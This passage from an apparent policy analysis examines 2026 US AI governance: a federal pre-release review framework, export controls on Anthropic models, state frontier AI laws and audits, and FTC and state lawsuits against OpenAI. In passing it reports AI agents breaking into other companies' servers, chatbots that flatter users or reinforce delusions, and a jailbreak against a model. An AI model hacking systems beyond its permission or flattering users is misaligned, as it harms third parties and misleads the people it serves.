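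A classified test result would be harder to handle. Suppose a developer's own tests find little danger, but the NSA's classified test shows that the model can break into a common type of industrial control system. The developer can redact the NSA's finding, but if it publishes its own conclusion that the risk is low, it may break the state's ban on misleading statements. It could avoid the problem by publishing its own test results without a general assurance of safety, although readers would then learn less.

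SB 53 makes an exception for duties that strictly conflict with a federal contract. If a testing agreement counts as such a contract, a nondisclosure clause in it might release the developer from part of its duty to the public. But a court might be reluctant to read the exception that broadly, because the developer would have agreed to the clause voluntarily.

A staged release can also make the report due earlier. Under state law, giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation is not deployment, but a trusted partner that uses the model to defend its own network is doing more than evaluating it. If GPT-5.6 was above the 10^26 threshold and its preview counted as deployment, OpenAI's report was due on 26 June, 13 days before the public could use the model. That caused no difficulty because OpenAI announced the preview. An early deadline would be a problem if the government wanted to keep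 a model's existence secret while partners fixed the weaknesses the model had found.

#### Foreign customers, staff and evaluators

The June directive is the clearest case of operational incoherence in these events. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by withdrawing both models from everyone, including the Americans whom the directive allowed to use them. With enough notice, Anthropic might have built a system to check nationality and kept serving permitted users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider such controls, which would require collecting more personal information about their users.

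The ban on foreign employees could have worked against the directive's purpose. Rozenshtein observes that such a control might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the security problem. The same staff may also run the tests that a developer has promised in its frontier AI framework. Replacing them with only American citizens would create another legal risk, because the directive did not cover lawful permanent residents and federal law generally forbids employers to reject them for not being citizens.

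The directive also covered most of the British government's testers, who had examined Fable before its release. Anthropic broke no known duty by cutting them off, but a similar ban a few weeks later could have led a developer to break EU law. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and fine a developer that refuses. The Commission could begin enforcing those rules on 2 August, about a month after Commerce lifted the controls. If the Commission demanded access for its own European staff during such a ban, the developer would have to disobey either the Commission or the US government, unless Commerce granted a licence or the Commission appointed American experts to do the testing.

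#### Release dates and published promises

A delay is unlikely to make a developer break its published framework, because such frameworks normally do not promise a release date. Government approval does not oblige the developer to release the model. If officials clear a model on 9 July and the developer's promised tests will take until 20 July, the developer can wait until then to release it.

The reported limits on staff access could be more difficult. Suppose a developer has promised three weeks of tests on the final version of each model, and the government wants a nearly final version for 30 days. If safety staff keep their access, the tests can take place during those 30 days. If they don't, the two periods must run one after the other, for a total of 51 days. The developer can still meet both obligations, so this would be divergence, but the delay could be expensive in a market where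 competitors release new models every few months.

The government may also want to give early access to an organisation that the developer's framework would exclude. The developer can reject that partner if the arrangement is voluntary. If it feels unable to refuse and complies, it could face a state penalty for breaking its framework, because an informal federal request, unlike a valid federal order, does not override state law.

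### Does this amount to licensing without rules?

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration has created "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime" without authority from Congress. Officials decide what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. The think tank leans left, but critics elsewhere on the political spectrum agree. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the system a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

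Under a licensing system, a company needs permission before it acts, officials can refuse, and the company is punished if it acts without permission. The GPT-5.6 release looks similar, because OpenAI waited until officials agreed. The government's account of the Fable dispute also suggests a penalty, since Commerce restricted the model after Anthropic declined to withdraw it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also cites an official who said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

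The evidence for "de facto licensing" comes from only two companies within one month, and one of them was already fighting the administration in court. The executive order could not have created a compulsory licence on its own because, as an article in Just Security points out, Trump invoked no statute that allowed it. Developers cooperate because officials might use some other power if they don't. The term fairly describes how the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI in June and July, but outsiders can't tell whether it still applies because they can't see how officials have used the framework since August.

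The Center for American Progress is most worried about abuse. In its hypothetical examples, a president holds back one company's model while approving a competitor's, or gives one political party early access to a powerful model and denies it to the other. Secrecy would make such favouritism hard to detect. The think tank accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and even that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict such models, with required disclosure and access to the courts. Anthropic also supports a government power to block unsafe releases, if a statute sets out a fair and open procedure based on technical evidence.

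The best defence of the government's approach is that security threats can require quick and confidential decisions. A jailbreak can spread online within hours, while a new regulation usually takes months. Publishing the tests would show attackers which abilities officials fear most, and would let a developer train a model to score just below the threshold. An official quoted in Transformer's article said Fable had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. A detailed public explanation could have exposed the weaknesses in that security.

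*The Anthropic episode*, an opinion article by Christakis, a European law professor, accepts that the directive may have reflected a legitimate security concern, but also that it may have been misguided or disproportionate. Another article in Just Security calls the classified test "a sturdy foundation" for reviewing frontier models and criticises the administration for not making the review mandatory. That author wants the government to have more power over releases, while the Center for American Progress mainly wants limits on how the president uses that power. A law could do both.

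Security concerns justify keeping the tests secret and acting quickly in an emergency, but they are a much weaker reason to hide the procedure. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, agrees that reviewing models before release is reasonable, but notes that export rules have used published thresholds for encryption and computer hardware for decades while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Officials could also publish how long a review may last and how a developer can appeal, which would reveal almost nothing to an attacker. Urgency also does not explain why Commerce gave no public reasons during the 18 days the controls lasted.

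A wider choice of remedies would also help. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government uses blunt tools because it has no trusted, standard way to evaluate these risks and no proportionate response when it finds a problem. For example, officials could have required Anthropic to block the reported technique within a week, and restricted the whole model only if the company failed to do so. That might have been too slow if the jailbreak was as dangerous as Sacks claimed, but a standard measure of severity would have given both sides a shared basis for arguing about the danger.

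### What outsiders cannot find out

Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, the federal law on public access to government records, and then sued to obtain it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The request also covered the terms for companies, the list of trusted partners and the legal basis for the arrangement.

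On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of these records, which lists a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld that document under three exemptions, which protect classified information, information that other statutes keep secret, and privileged material such as internal deliberations.

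The Next Web reported in August that the framework was not classified, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it is. Officials may have classified some or all of it later, or the report may have been wrong. The exemption for internal deliberations also seems a poor fit for a finished document that officials had already discussed with outside companies.

The secrecy leaves basic questions unanswered. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent assessments. De Mooy adds that nobody has published the criteria for choosing the roughly 100 organisations with approved access, or explained when the 30 days start and what happens when they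 run out. CAISI might have answered some questions about test results, but the administration reportedly told it in June to stop publishing its model assessments.

A company outside the process may also not know that its next model will qualify for review until officials contact it, perhaps after it has promised customers a release date. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or what its thresholds were.

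State officials face a similar difficulty when they enforce their own laws. A developer may remove a passage from its transparency report and cite its federal obligations. Without the framework or the testing agreement, California's attorney general cannot easily tell whether those obligations require the redaction or the developer prefers not to publish the information.

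## What do auditors and industry bodies add?

State officials usually see the same redacted safety documents that a developer shows the public. From 2028, Illinois will require developers to let an independent auditor read the full versions every year. No other provision in the three state laws gives an outsider this much access to the company. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and auditors have no agreed standard for how safe a frontier model must be.

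### How a private body gains power over a developer

The table shows the main ways an auditor or industry group can gain power over a developer.

| Source of power | Example | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Illinois requires a yearly audit | The attorney general can seek a civil penalty |
| Contract | A hospital buys only from developers with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The developer loses the sale, or owes damages if it has already signed |
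| Membership | The Frontier Model Forum asks members to share information about threats | The developer may have to leave the Forum |
| A law that refers to industry practice | A developer writes a test recommended by the Forum into its frontier AI framework, then skips it | The attorney general can seek a penalty for breaking the framework |

Despite the reference to industry practice, a developer could probably reject one of the Forum's recommendations and still comply by explaining why in its framework.

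### What the Illinois audit covers

The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The developer must hire an auditor every year, but the Illinois General Assembly set no deadline for finishing the audit. A company that hired its first auditor in December 2028 might not publish a report until well into 2029.

The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which covers frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of risk from internal use, misleading statements and redactions. The rules on incident reports, ownership filings and whistleblowers are in other sections, so an auditor could find a company compliant with the audited section even if it had illegally kept an incident from the state. This gap is narrower in practice, because every framework must describe how the developer identifies and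 responds to incidents, and the auditor checks whether the developer follows its framework.

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. The auditor lists its methods, the information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs the report.

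The Illinois bill, as the state Senate passed it, sets a penalty for failing to have an audit done but none for an unfavourable report. To fine a developer over an auditor's findings, the attorney general would still have to prove the violation the auditor described.

The Act's independence rules prohibit the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and prohibit fees that depend on the audit's result. The Act doesn't define a financial interest, require the developer to change auditors after a set number of years, or limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. An auditor that earned 80 percent of its revenue from one developer would have a strong reason to keep that client happy.

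State officials receive only the redacted report and have no right to the full one on request. The developer can remove material only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as security allows. If officials hold an unredacted audit report, the Act exempts it from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some of these reports, perhaps during an investigation.

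### Does New York also require an audit?

Published summaries disagree on whether state laws require AI developers to be audited. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists a yearly independent audit among a large developer's duties, and JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* also refers to audit obligations. MultiState reports that neither New York nor California included a third-party audit in its final law.

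The March 2026 amendment to New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced the earlier text with a new article, which does not require a developer to hire an auditor. The article refers to outside assessors in only two places. The developer must describe in its framework how it uses them, and state in each transparency report how far they were involved.

The Davis Wright Tremaine summary came out three months before the amendment. The JD Supra article does not reflect the final text either, since it gives a start date of 1 July 2027 and the final Act takes effect on 1 January. Illinois is therefore the only one of the three states with a compulsory audit, as *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) and Latham & Watkins both note.

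New York's regulator could try to use its rulemaking power to require an audit, but a developer would have a good argument that the legislature had already decided against one.

### Licensed verifiers

Illinois does not license its auditors. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes another model, in which the government would license private experts called independent verification organisations (IVOs) to judge whether AI systems are safe enough. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the model, wants the government to define the safety outcomes that AI systems must achieve. Licensed IVOs would compete to check for those outcomes, and companies would opt in to gain public trust and "legal clarity". The approach draws on the theory of regulatory markets, in which private regulators compete under government supervision. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification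 Frameworks for AI Governance* calls Gillian Hadfield a key architect of that theory for AI.

The main advantage of using licensed verifiers is flexibility. Legislators could set a goal, such as preventing an AI model from helping novices make biological weapons, and specialists could update the tests without waiting for a new law. The main danger is that developers would choose the most lenient verifier. Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that issued securities also chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The government could withdraw a lenient verifier's licence, but it would need enough expertise to recognise the leniency.

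Virginia considered licensing IVOs but decided to study the idea first. The original bill would have let IVOs apply to a state technology agency for a licence, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *SB384* (2026). The final version passed 84 to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other, and Governor Abigail Spanberger signed it in April, as Fathom (2026) reported.

The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* directs a legislative commission to assess whether a system of IVOs is feasible. The commission must consider the size of the risks, whether measurable indicators of risk exist, what other states are doing and what the system would cost. It examines licensing only if it first recommends creating such a system. Its report was due by 1 November 2026. The Act places no duty on AI developers.

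California went further in September 2026. SB 813 creates an official status for IVOs, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Neither Act requires a developer to have an audit, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to "new audit requirements". The final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states explicitly that it does not require an audit, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the scheme as voluntary.

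SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs. The agency must consider an applicant's technical expertise, its independence and how it assesses risk. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, for example after a conflict of interest or a lapse in cybersecurity. But the Act doesn't require the agency to set a level of safety that models must reach. In Fathom's proposal, setting that level is the government's main job.

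The Act also offers developers less legal protection than an earlier draft would have. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the draft would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the person suing proved otherwise. In the final Act, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A carelessly issued certificate is therefore less likely to defeat a victim's claim, but companies also have less reason to pay for certification.

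### Keeping a promise and being safe

Illinois requires a compliance audit to check whether a company took the measures it said it would take. In Fathom's model, IVOs would judge adequacy, meaning whether those measures make the AI model safe enough.

The two are hard to separate when a promise is vague. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that its safeguards will "reliably block" requests for help with biological weapons. In a test, the safeguards block 980 of 1,000 such requests, and the developer releases the model.

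Auditor A measures reliability by the share of requests blocked and uses a pass mark of 95 percent. The safeguards blocked 98 percent, so Auditor A finds that the developer kept its promise.

Auditor B asks whether a persistent attacker would get through. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. Auditor B concludes that the safeguards are unreliable and the developer broke its promise. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures, which suggests the actual chance is higher.

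Both auditors are competent and agree on the test results. They disagree because the framework doesn't define "reliably". The Illinois Act doesn't define it either, and it lets the developer choose its auditor, so a developer that received Auditor B's report one year could hire Auditor A the next.

If the company had promised in its framework to block at least 95 percent of requests in a named test, both auditors would have found it compliant. Auditor B might still consider 95 percent much too low, but the Illinois audit doesn't require an opinion on that. A company can therefore get a good report by making precise but modest promises and keeping them.

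The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to financial accounting firms. The comparison works for independence and access to records, but not for the standard auditors apply. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against published accounting rules that the company didn't write, while an Illinois auditor mostly checks a developer against the developer's own framework.

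An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have created minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for systems that substantially exceed the minimum, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. An auditor could then have reported separately on each set. The final Act doesn't require the two sets of standards.

Limiting the first audits to compliance is still reasonable. Without an agreed measure of safety, an auditor who decided whether a developer's safety measures were adequate would in effect be making public policy, and another auditor could decide the opposite. But readers should not take a good compliance report as evidence that a model is safe.

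### Do the published standards agree?

Industry bodies and standards organisations have published a lot of guidance that could help auditors, but it leaves each developer to make the hardest decision, which is how much risk to accept.

The Frontier Model Forum's work is the closest in subject to the state laws. In 2025 it published technical reports on testing for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, risk thresholds and outside assessments. The reports describe options and emerging practice among developers but do not set one threshold for every member.

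NIST's guidance is broader. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework explains how an organisation can identify, measure and manage risks, but expressly does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable. A 2024 supplement on generative AI covers 12 risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. NIST issued a second draft of its guidance on the misuse of powerful general-purpose models in January 2025, and a draft on automated testing of language models a year later.

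The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is different because a company can get a certificate for meeting it. It requires the company to run a system for managing AI risks, with policies, responsibilities and regular reviews. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the certificate doesn't show that its models are safe. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates.

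NIST's framework and the international standards define risk differently. NIST defines it as a combination of the probability of an event and the size of its consequences. The international standards define it as the effect, positive or negative, of uncertainty on objectives. A company can translate between the two definitions, so the difference causes extra work but no direct conflict.

Differences between thresholds matter more. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The state laws' threshold is far lower, at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A model that could help someone kill 200 people in one attack would exceed the legal threshold for casualties but not OpenAI's. A developer that used only OpenAI's definition might leave out risks that the law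 requires its framework to cover.

Companies also name and define their warning levels differently. OpenAI's 2025 framework used "High" and "Critical" capability, while Google DeepMind's used "critical capability levels". An auditor who found that a model from each company had reached a "critical" level could not conclude that the models were equally dangerous.

### Repeated audits and scarce auditors

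Illinois is the only state that requires an audit, so developers won't face duplicate state audits in 2028, but they may still have several outside reviews of the same controls. One company could need an Illinois audit, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its customers and an outside evaluation under the EU Code of Practice, and all three reviewers could ask how it protects its model weights.

More states may follow Illinois, and Congress is also considering audit proposals. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit" and sees California's new Acts as preparation for later requirements, according to MLex (2026).

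California's register could also affect audits for other states. From 2029, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines this as an audit of controls "necessary for compliance with state law". "State law" in a Californian statute would normally mean Californian law, so an Illinois audit might fall outside the definition. But an auditor examining a shared framework in San Francisco would be checking controls that California also requires. A cautious auditor would register and follow both states' independence rules, which differ but don't conflict.

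There may be few auditors to hire. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026), a column in CPA Practice Advisor, argues that Illinois has described "a profession that does not exist". The Act requires experience with specialists in frontier model safety, and many of those specialists work for the developers or own shares in them. The market is also small. If only five companies need an audit each year, a new audit firm may struggle to find enough clients to avoid depending on any one of them.

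Technical work can also be expensive. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used $400,000 in tokens (the units of text that companies charge for when someone uses a model) during one inquiry into the Hugging Face incident. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI paid for the credits. While $400,000 is only 0.08 percent of the $500 million revenue threshold, it would be a heavy expense for a small auditor. The Illinois Act allows a developer to pay for an audit, so it would probably be lawful for the developer to provide testing credits too, but the auditor would then depend on the developer for the means to investigate it.

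### Access, security and candour

Auditors need to see sensitive material, but each extra person with access increases the risk of a leak. To reduce that risk, Illinois lets a developer require auditors to review material on the developer's premises, and restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. These limits could also weaken the audit.

The Act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". In accounting, those standards require an auditor to keep enough records for another experienced auditor to understand the work. An auditor who could not take notes would struggle to meet that requirement. The auditor and developer could agree to keep the working papers in a locked room at the developer's office, but the auditor would then have to rely on the developer to preserve them. Federal secrecy rules or an export order could restrict access further,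 especially for auditors who are foreign nationals.

Getting candid answers from staff is a harder problem because the report goes to the attorney general, who can sue the developer. Suppose an engineer knows the company skipped a promised test because a release was late. If the engineer tells the auditor, the company may fix its process, but the admission could lead to a penalty of up to $1 million. Company lawyers might therefore tell staff to answer only the question asked. If the auditor's working papers reach state officials, the Act exempts them from public records requests, but it doesn't stop the attorney general from using the findings against the company.

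Keeping the findings from the attorney general would be worse, because a company could then ignore the auditor without consequence. The auditor's right to see documents also makes it harder for a company to hide a skipped test by saying nothing, since the records may show that the test never took place.

### Would one shared audit help?

Common standards and a single audit would ease most of these problems. Suppose three states each required a 1,000-hour audit, and 700 of those hours covered controls that all three states examined. Separate audits would take 3,000 hours, while one shared review of the common controls plus 300 hours on each state's own rules would take 1,600. Scarce auditors could then serve nearly twice as many companies, and fewer people would need access to secret material.

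The three state laws require frameworks on the same ten topics, so most of the groundwork for sharing audits across states already exists. SB 813 also directs California's agency to minimise duplication where practicable, including by accepting audits prepared for similar requirements. The states would still have to agree on whether to recognise one another's audits.

Agreed definitions would also prevent disputes like the one between Auditors A and B. A standard could require a developer to report both the share of harmful requests its safeguards block and how often attackers succeed after 50 attempts. It wouldn't have to set an acceptable level of risk, so states could agree on the measurements before settling the limits.

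If the three states share one audit, they all miss any fault the auditor misses. A new lead auditor every few years would reduce that risk. A shared audit could also make companies less candid, because three attorneys general would learn of each admission and each could seek a penalty. The states could offset this by giving a developer a short period to correct minor failures the audit finds, while keeping full penalties for serious or concealed ones.

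## What do the FTC and state attorneys general add?

At least nine states sued OpenAI between June and October 2026, and none of them was California, New York or Illinois. Their attorneys general used ordinary consumer protection law, which applies to AI developers as it does to any other business. This law has no computing threshold or list of catastrophic risks, so it can cover models and incidents that the frontier AI laws do not. But it also lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 50 states judge the same company's safety measures separately, and each can ask for different changes.

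### What counts as unfair or deceptive

Under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, a company's claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

A practice can be unfair even if the company made no claims. It must be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and the benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh that injury. Suppose a developer promised nothing about safety but sold a coding agent that it knew often deleted customers' files. If customers had no way of knowing this, the FTC could call the sale unfair.

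The FTC usually has to obtain an order against a company first and can seek fines only if the company disobeys it, unless the company also broke a more specific rule. A state attorney general can often seek a penalty for a first violation. In its suit against OpenAI, Arkansas asked for $10,000 per violation and another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*).

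### How a framework becomes a promise to customers

Because a frontier AI framework is public, the FTC or any state attorney general could argue that a company misled its customers by not following its framework.

Privacy law already works this way. California has required commercial websites to post a privacy policy since 2004, and the FTC has charged companies with deception for breaking theirs. A state's requirement to publish a policy is no defence, because the company chose what to promise in it.

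Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside experts will test every frontier model before release, and the company then releases a model without the test. Several authorities could act on the same omission:

- California's attorney general could seek up to $1 million under SB 53.
- The FTC could charge the company with deception and seek an order governing its future conduct.
- Arkansas's attorney general could charge it with deception under Arkansas law, although Arkansas has no frontier AI law. Other states could do the same under their own laws.

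The penalty would depend on how a court counted violations. If the false promise were a single violation, the basic Arkansas penalty would be at most $10,000. If the court counted one violation for each of 100,000 subscribers in the state, the maximum would be $1 billion, a thousand times California's maximum. Judges have discretion and would be unlikely to impose that much, but the possibility gives the state a strong position in settlement talks.

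Such a case would not be easy to win. Many frameworks use general language, and a court might find no promise specific enough to be false. The promise must also have mattered to customers. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes has probably never read the framework and may not care about a skipped biological weapons test. The case would be stronger if a hospital had checked the framework before buying, or if the company had repeated the promise in its advertising.

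No regulator appears to have brought a case like this yet. The closest example is the states' claim that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, reported in Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). That claim concerns the company's general assurances about safety, not a specific commitment in its framework.

### Investigations and lawsuits so far

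The table lists the main actions against frontier developers since late 2025.

| Date | Authority | Target | Action | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 42 attorneys general | 13 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI | Letter | Chatbots that flatter users or reinforce delusions |
| June 2026 | Florida | OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | Lawsuit | Negligent design and false claims of safety |
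| 12 June 2026 | A coalition of states | OpenAI | Subpoena | Advertising, user engagement, personal and health data, minors and older people |
| 14 October 2026 | FTC | Anthropic and OpenAI | Demands for documents | Safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy |
| 14 October 2026 | Eight states | OpenAI | Eight lawsuits | Harm to users, false claims of safety, and agents that hacked other companies |
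| 26 October 2026 | FTC | Anthropic executives | Demands for testimony | The same FTC investigation |

The December letter had no legal force, but its signatories warned that companies without better safeguards might be breaking state law. Their requests included outside audits, which Illinois will not require until more than two years after the letter.

It is unclear how many states were behind the June subpoena. New York issued it on behalf of a bipartisan coalition of 42 states, according to Today.Az's *OpenAI investigated by 42 US State attorneys general over safety* (2026). An Associated Press (AP) story published by ABC News, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026), mentioned only "several states", and the dozen attorneys general the AP contacted had not replied. The subpoena also covered "deep learning models" and sycophancy, a model's tendency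 to tell users what they want to hear, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Goddard's *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (2026).

The FTC began its investigation in the summer, and a spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and that the agency planned to send demands to other AI organisations later. On 26 October, the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives. Individuals at other AI companies received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic has told investors that the investigation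 could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump created. In October the force announced that every AI company must notify the government immediately of incidents and fix the problem, Curi reported. A company that complies may therefore be informing an official whose agency is investigating it. Unless the government promises otherwise, the company has no protection like CIRCIA's limits on how regulators can use incident reports.

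In the October lawsuits, the states cited incidents in which OpenAI agents broke into other companies' systems. The frontier AI laws do not always cover such incidents, but consumer law does not fit them neatly either. Hugging Face, whose servers OpenAI's agents entered in July, was not a customer whom OpenAI had misled about ChatGPT. The states therefore have to argue that the break-in made OpenAI's assurances to its own users false, or that releasing such systems was unfair to the public.

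### How states form coalitions

No statute governs how attorneys general work together. Usually one or two offices that have started an investigation invite others to join, often through the National Association of Attorneys General. The lead offices tend to have experienced staff or a strong state law, and coalitions often choose a Democrat and a Republican to lead so the case doesn't look partisan. The leads and a small committee send the demands, hire experts and negotiate. The other offices comment on the draft terms, and each attorney general decides whether to sign. States that settle usually file the terms in their own courts, because a lead state cannot bind the others.

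A joint settlement with state attorneys general can spare a company separate negotiations with each state, but it may not cover every state. In November 2022 Google agreed to pay 40 states $391.5 million over claims that it had misled users about when it recorded their location. Oregon and Nebraska led the negotiations for the group. Arizona had settled alone for $85 million the month before, and California obtained another $93 million in 2023.

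The states have coordinated less closely against OpenAI. The eight October lawsuits were part of a joint effort, but each state filed its own, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A state can also join a coalition and still sue alone. If 42 states really were behind the June subpoena, only eight stayed out of it, but nine have now sued OpenAI separately, so at least one must have done both.

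Federal courts can send related federal lawsuits to one judge for pretrial matters, but no such procedure exists for cases in the courts of different states. In September a federal judge returned Florida's case to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). If the other eight cases also stay in state court, a different judge will set the timetable for each of the nine.

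### Why parallel cases are a burden

Even if every state's law were identical, a company would have to answer each investigation separately. For example, the FTC's demands and the states' subpoena overlap on marketing and privacy, but OpenAI cannot assume one set of documents will satisfy both. Investigators may choose different dates, define "safety incident" differently or want different employees' emails. Executives who testify in one case must also be consistent with what the company has told everyone else.

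Confidentiality is another difficulty. The FTC generally has to protect documents it obtains by subpoena, though it can share them with state investigators who agree to keep them confidential. State confidentiality rules vary. The risk of disclosure is greatest for documents that a company could normally withhold, such as its lawyers' report on an incident. Most federal appeals courts to consider the question have held that a company that voluntarily gives such a report to one agency can no longer withhold it from others. OpenAI might help the FTC by sharing its lawyers' report, but could then have to give it to the people suing the company. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) counted about 80 state and private injury lawsuits against OpenAI.

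These problems add work, but demands about user data could conflict directly. Companies generally have to preserve records that may be evidence. Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) reports that some of the October lawsuits ask for user data to be deleted. If one court ordered OpenAI to delete conversations that another had ordered it to keep, the company could not obey both orders and would have to ask one of the courts to change its order.

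In May 2025 a federal judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations, including those users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments to users, but it had to keep saving new conversations until late September.

The limits that states have requested on AI development could affect users outside those states. Arkansas is seeking a court order to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work, Stan reported. Florida has asked a court to block the company from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. OpenAI cannot stop developing a model only in Florida, so an order from the state court in Highlands County could affect users everywhere.

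If both courts granted these requests, each could choose its own monitor and standard. This would be divergence, because OpenAI could satisfy both courts by meeting every condition, but the slower monitor would set the timetable for the whole country. A direct conflict would arise if a federal agency with binding authority ordered tests that a state court had forbidden. The present federal testing programme is voluntary, so OpenAI could decline to take part while a state order lasted. The judges may also refuse the requests or grant something narrower.

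### Terms that bind one company

Settlements can also give one developer duties that its competitors don't have. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California used their authority over charities to set conditions for OpenAI's restructuring. The company agreed that a safety committee of its non-profit parent could halt the release of a model, even one that met the company's usual release conditions. Neither attorney general could use charity law to impose the same terms on Google or Microsoft, because no charity controls either company.

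In August 2026, Meta agreed to strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement that resolved claims by nearly every state, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). The terms cover social media, not frontier models, but the case helps explain why attorneys general expect this kind of lawsuit to work. The settlement didn't bind Meta's competitors, and Meta quickly urged them to adopt similar measures.

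No rule makes a settlement with one authority binding on the others. If OpenAI settled with the FTC, all nine states could continue their lawsuits. A company may therefore pay to settle with one authority and later have to accept stricter terms from another. It can reduce this risk by negotiating with all the authorities at once, but then the one that demands the most can delay the agreement.

### Filling a gap or making policy?

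Attorneys general argue that they are protecting the public where the federal government has not. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the court "to do what OpenAI will not do for itself" in a video quoted in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026).

The FTC's record gives this argument some support. In 2024 the agency ordered Rytr, a small AI writing company, to stop selling a tool that could generate fake customer reviews. A year later, under new leadership, it cancelled the order, partly because it thought the order burdened AI innovation. The argument weakened in October 2026, when the FTC sent its own subpoenas. But federal priorities can change again, and state attorneys general don't answer to the president.

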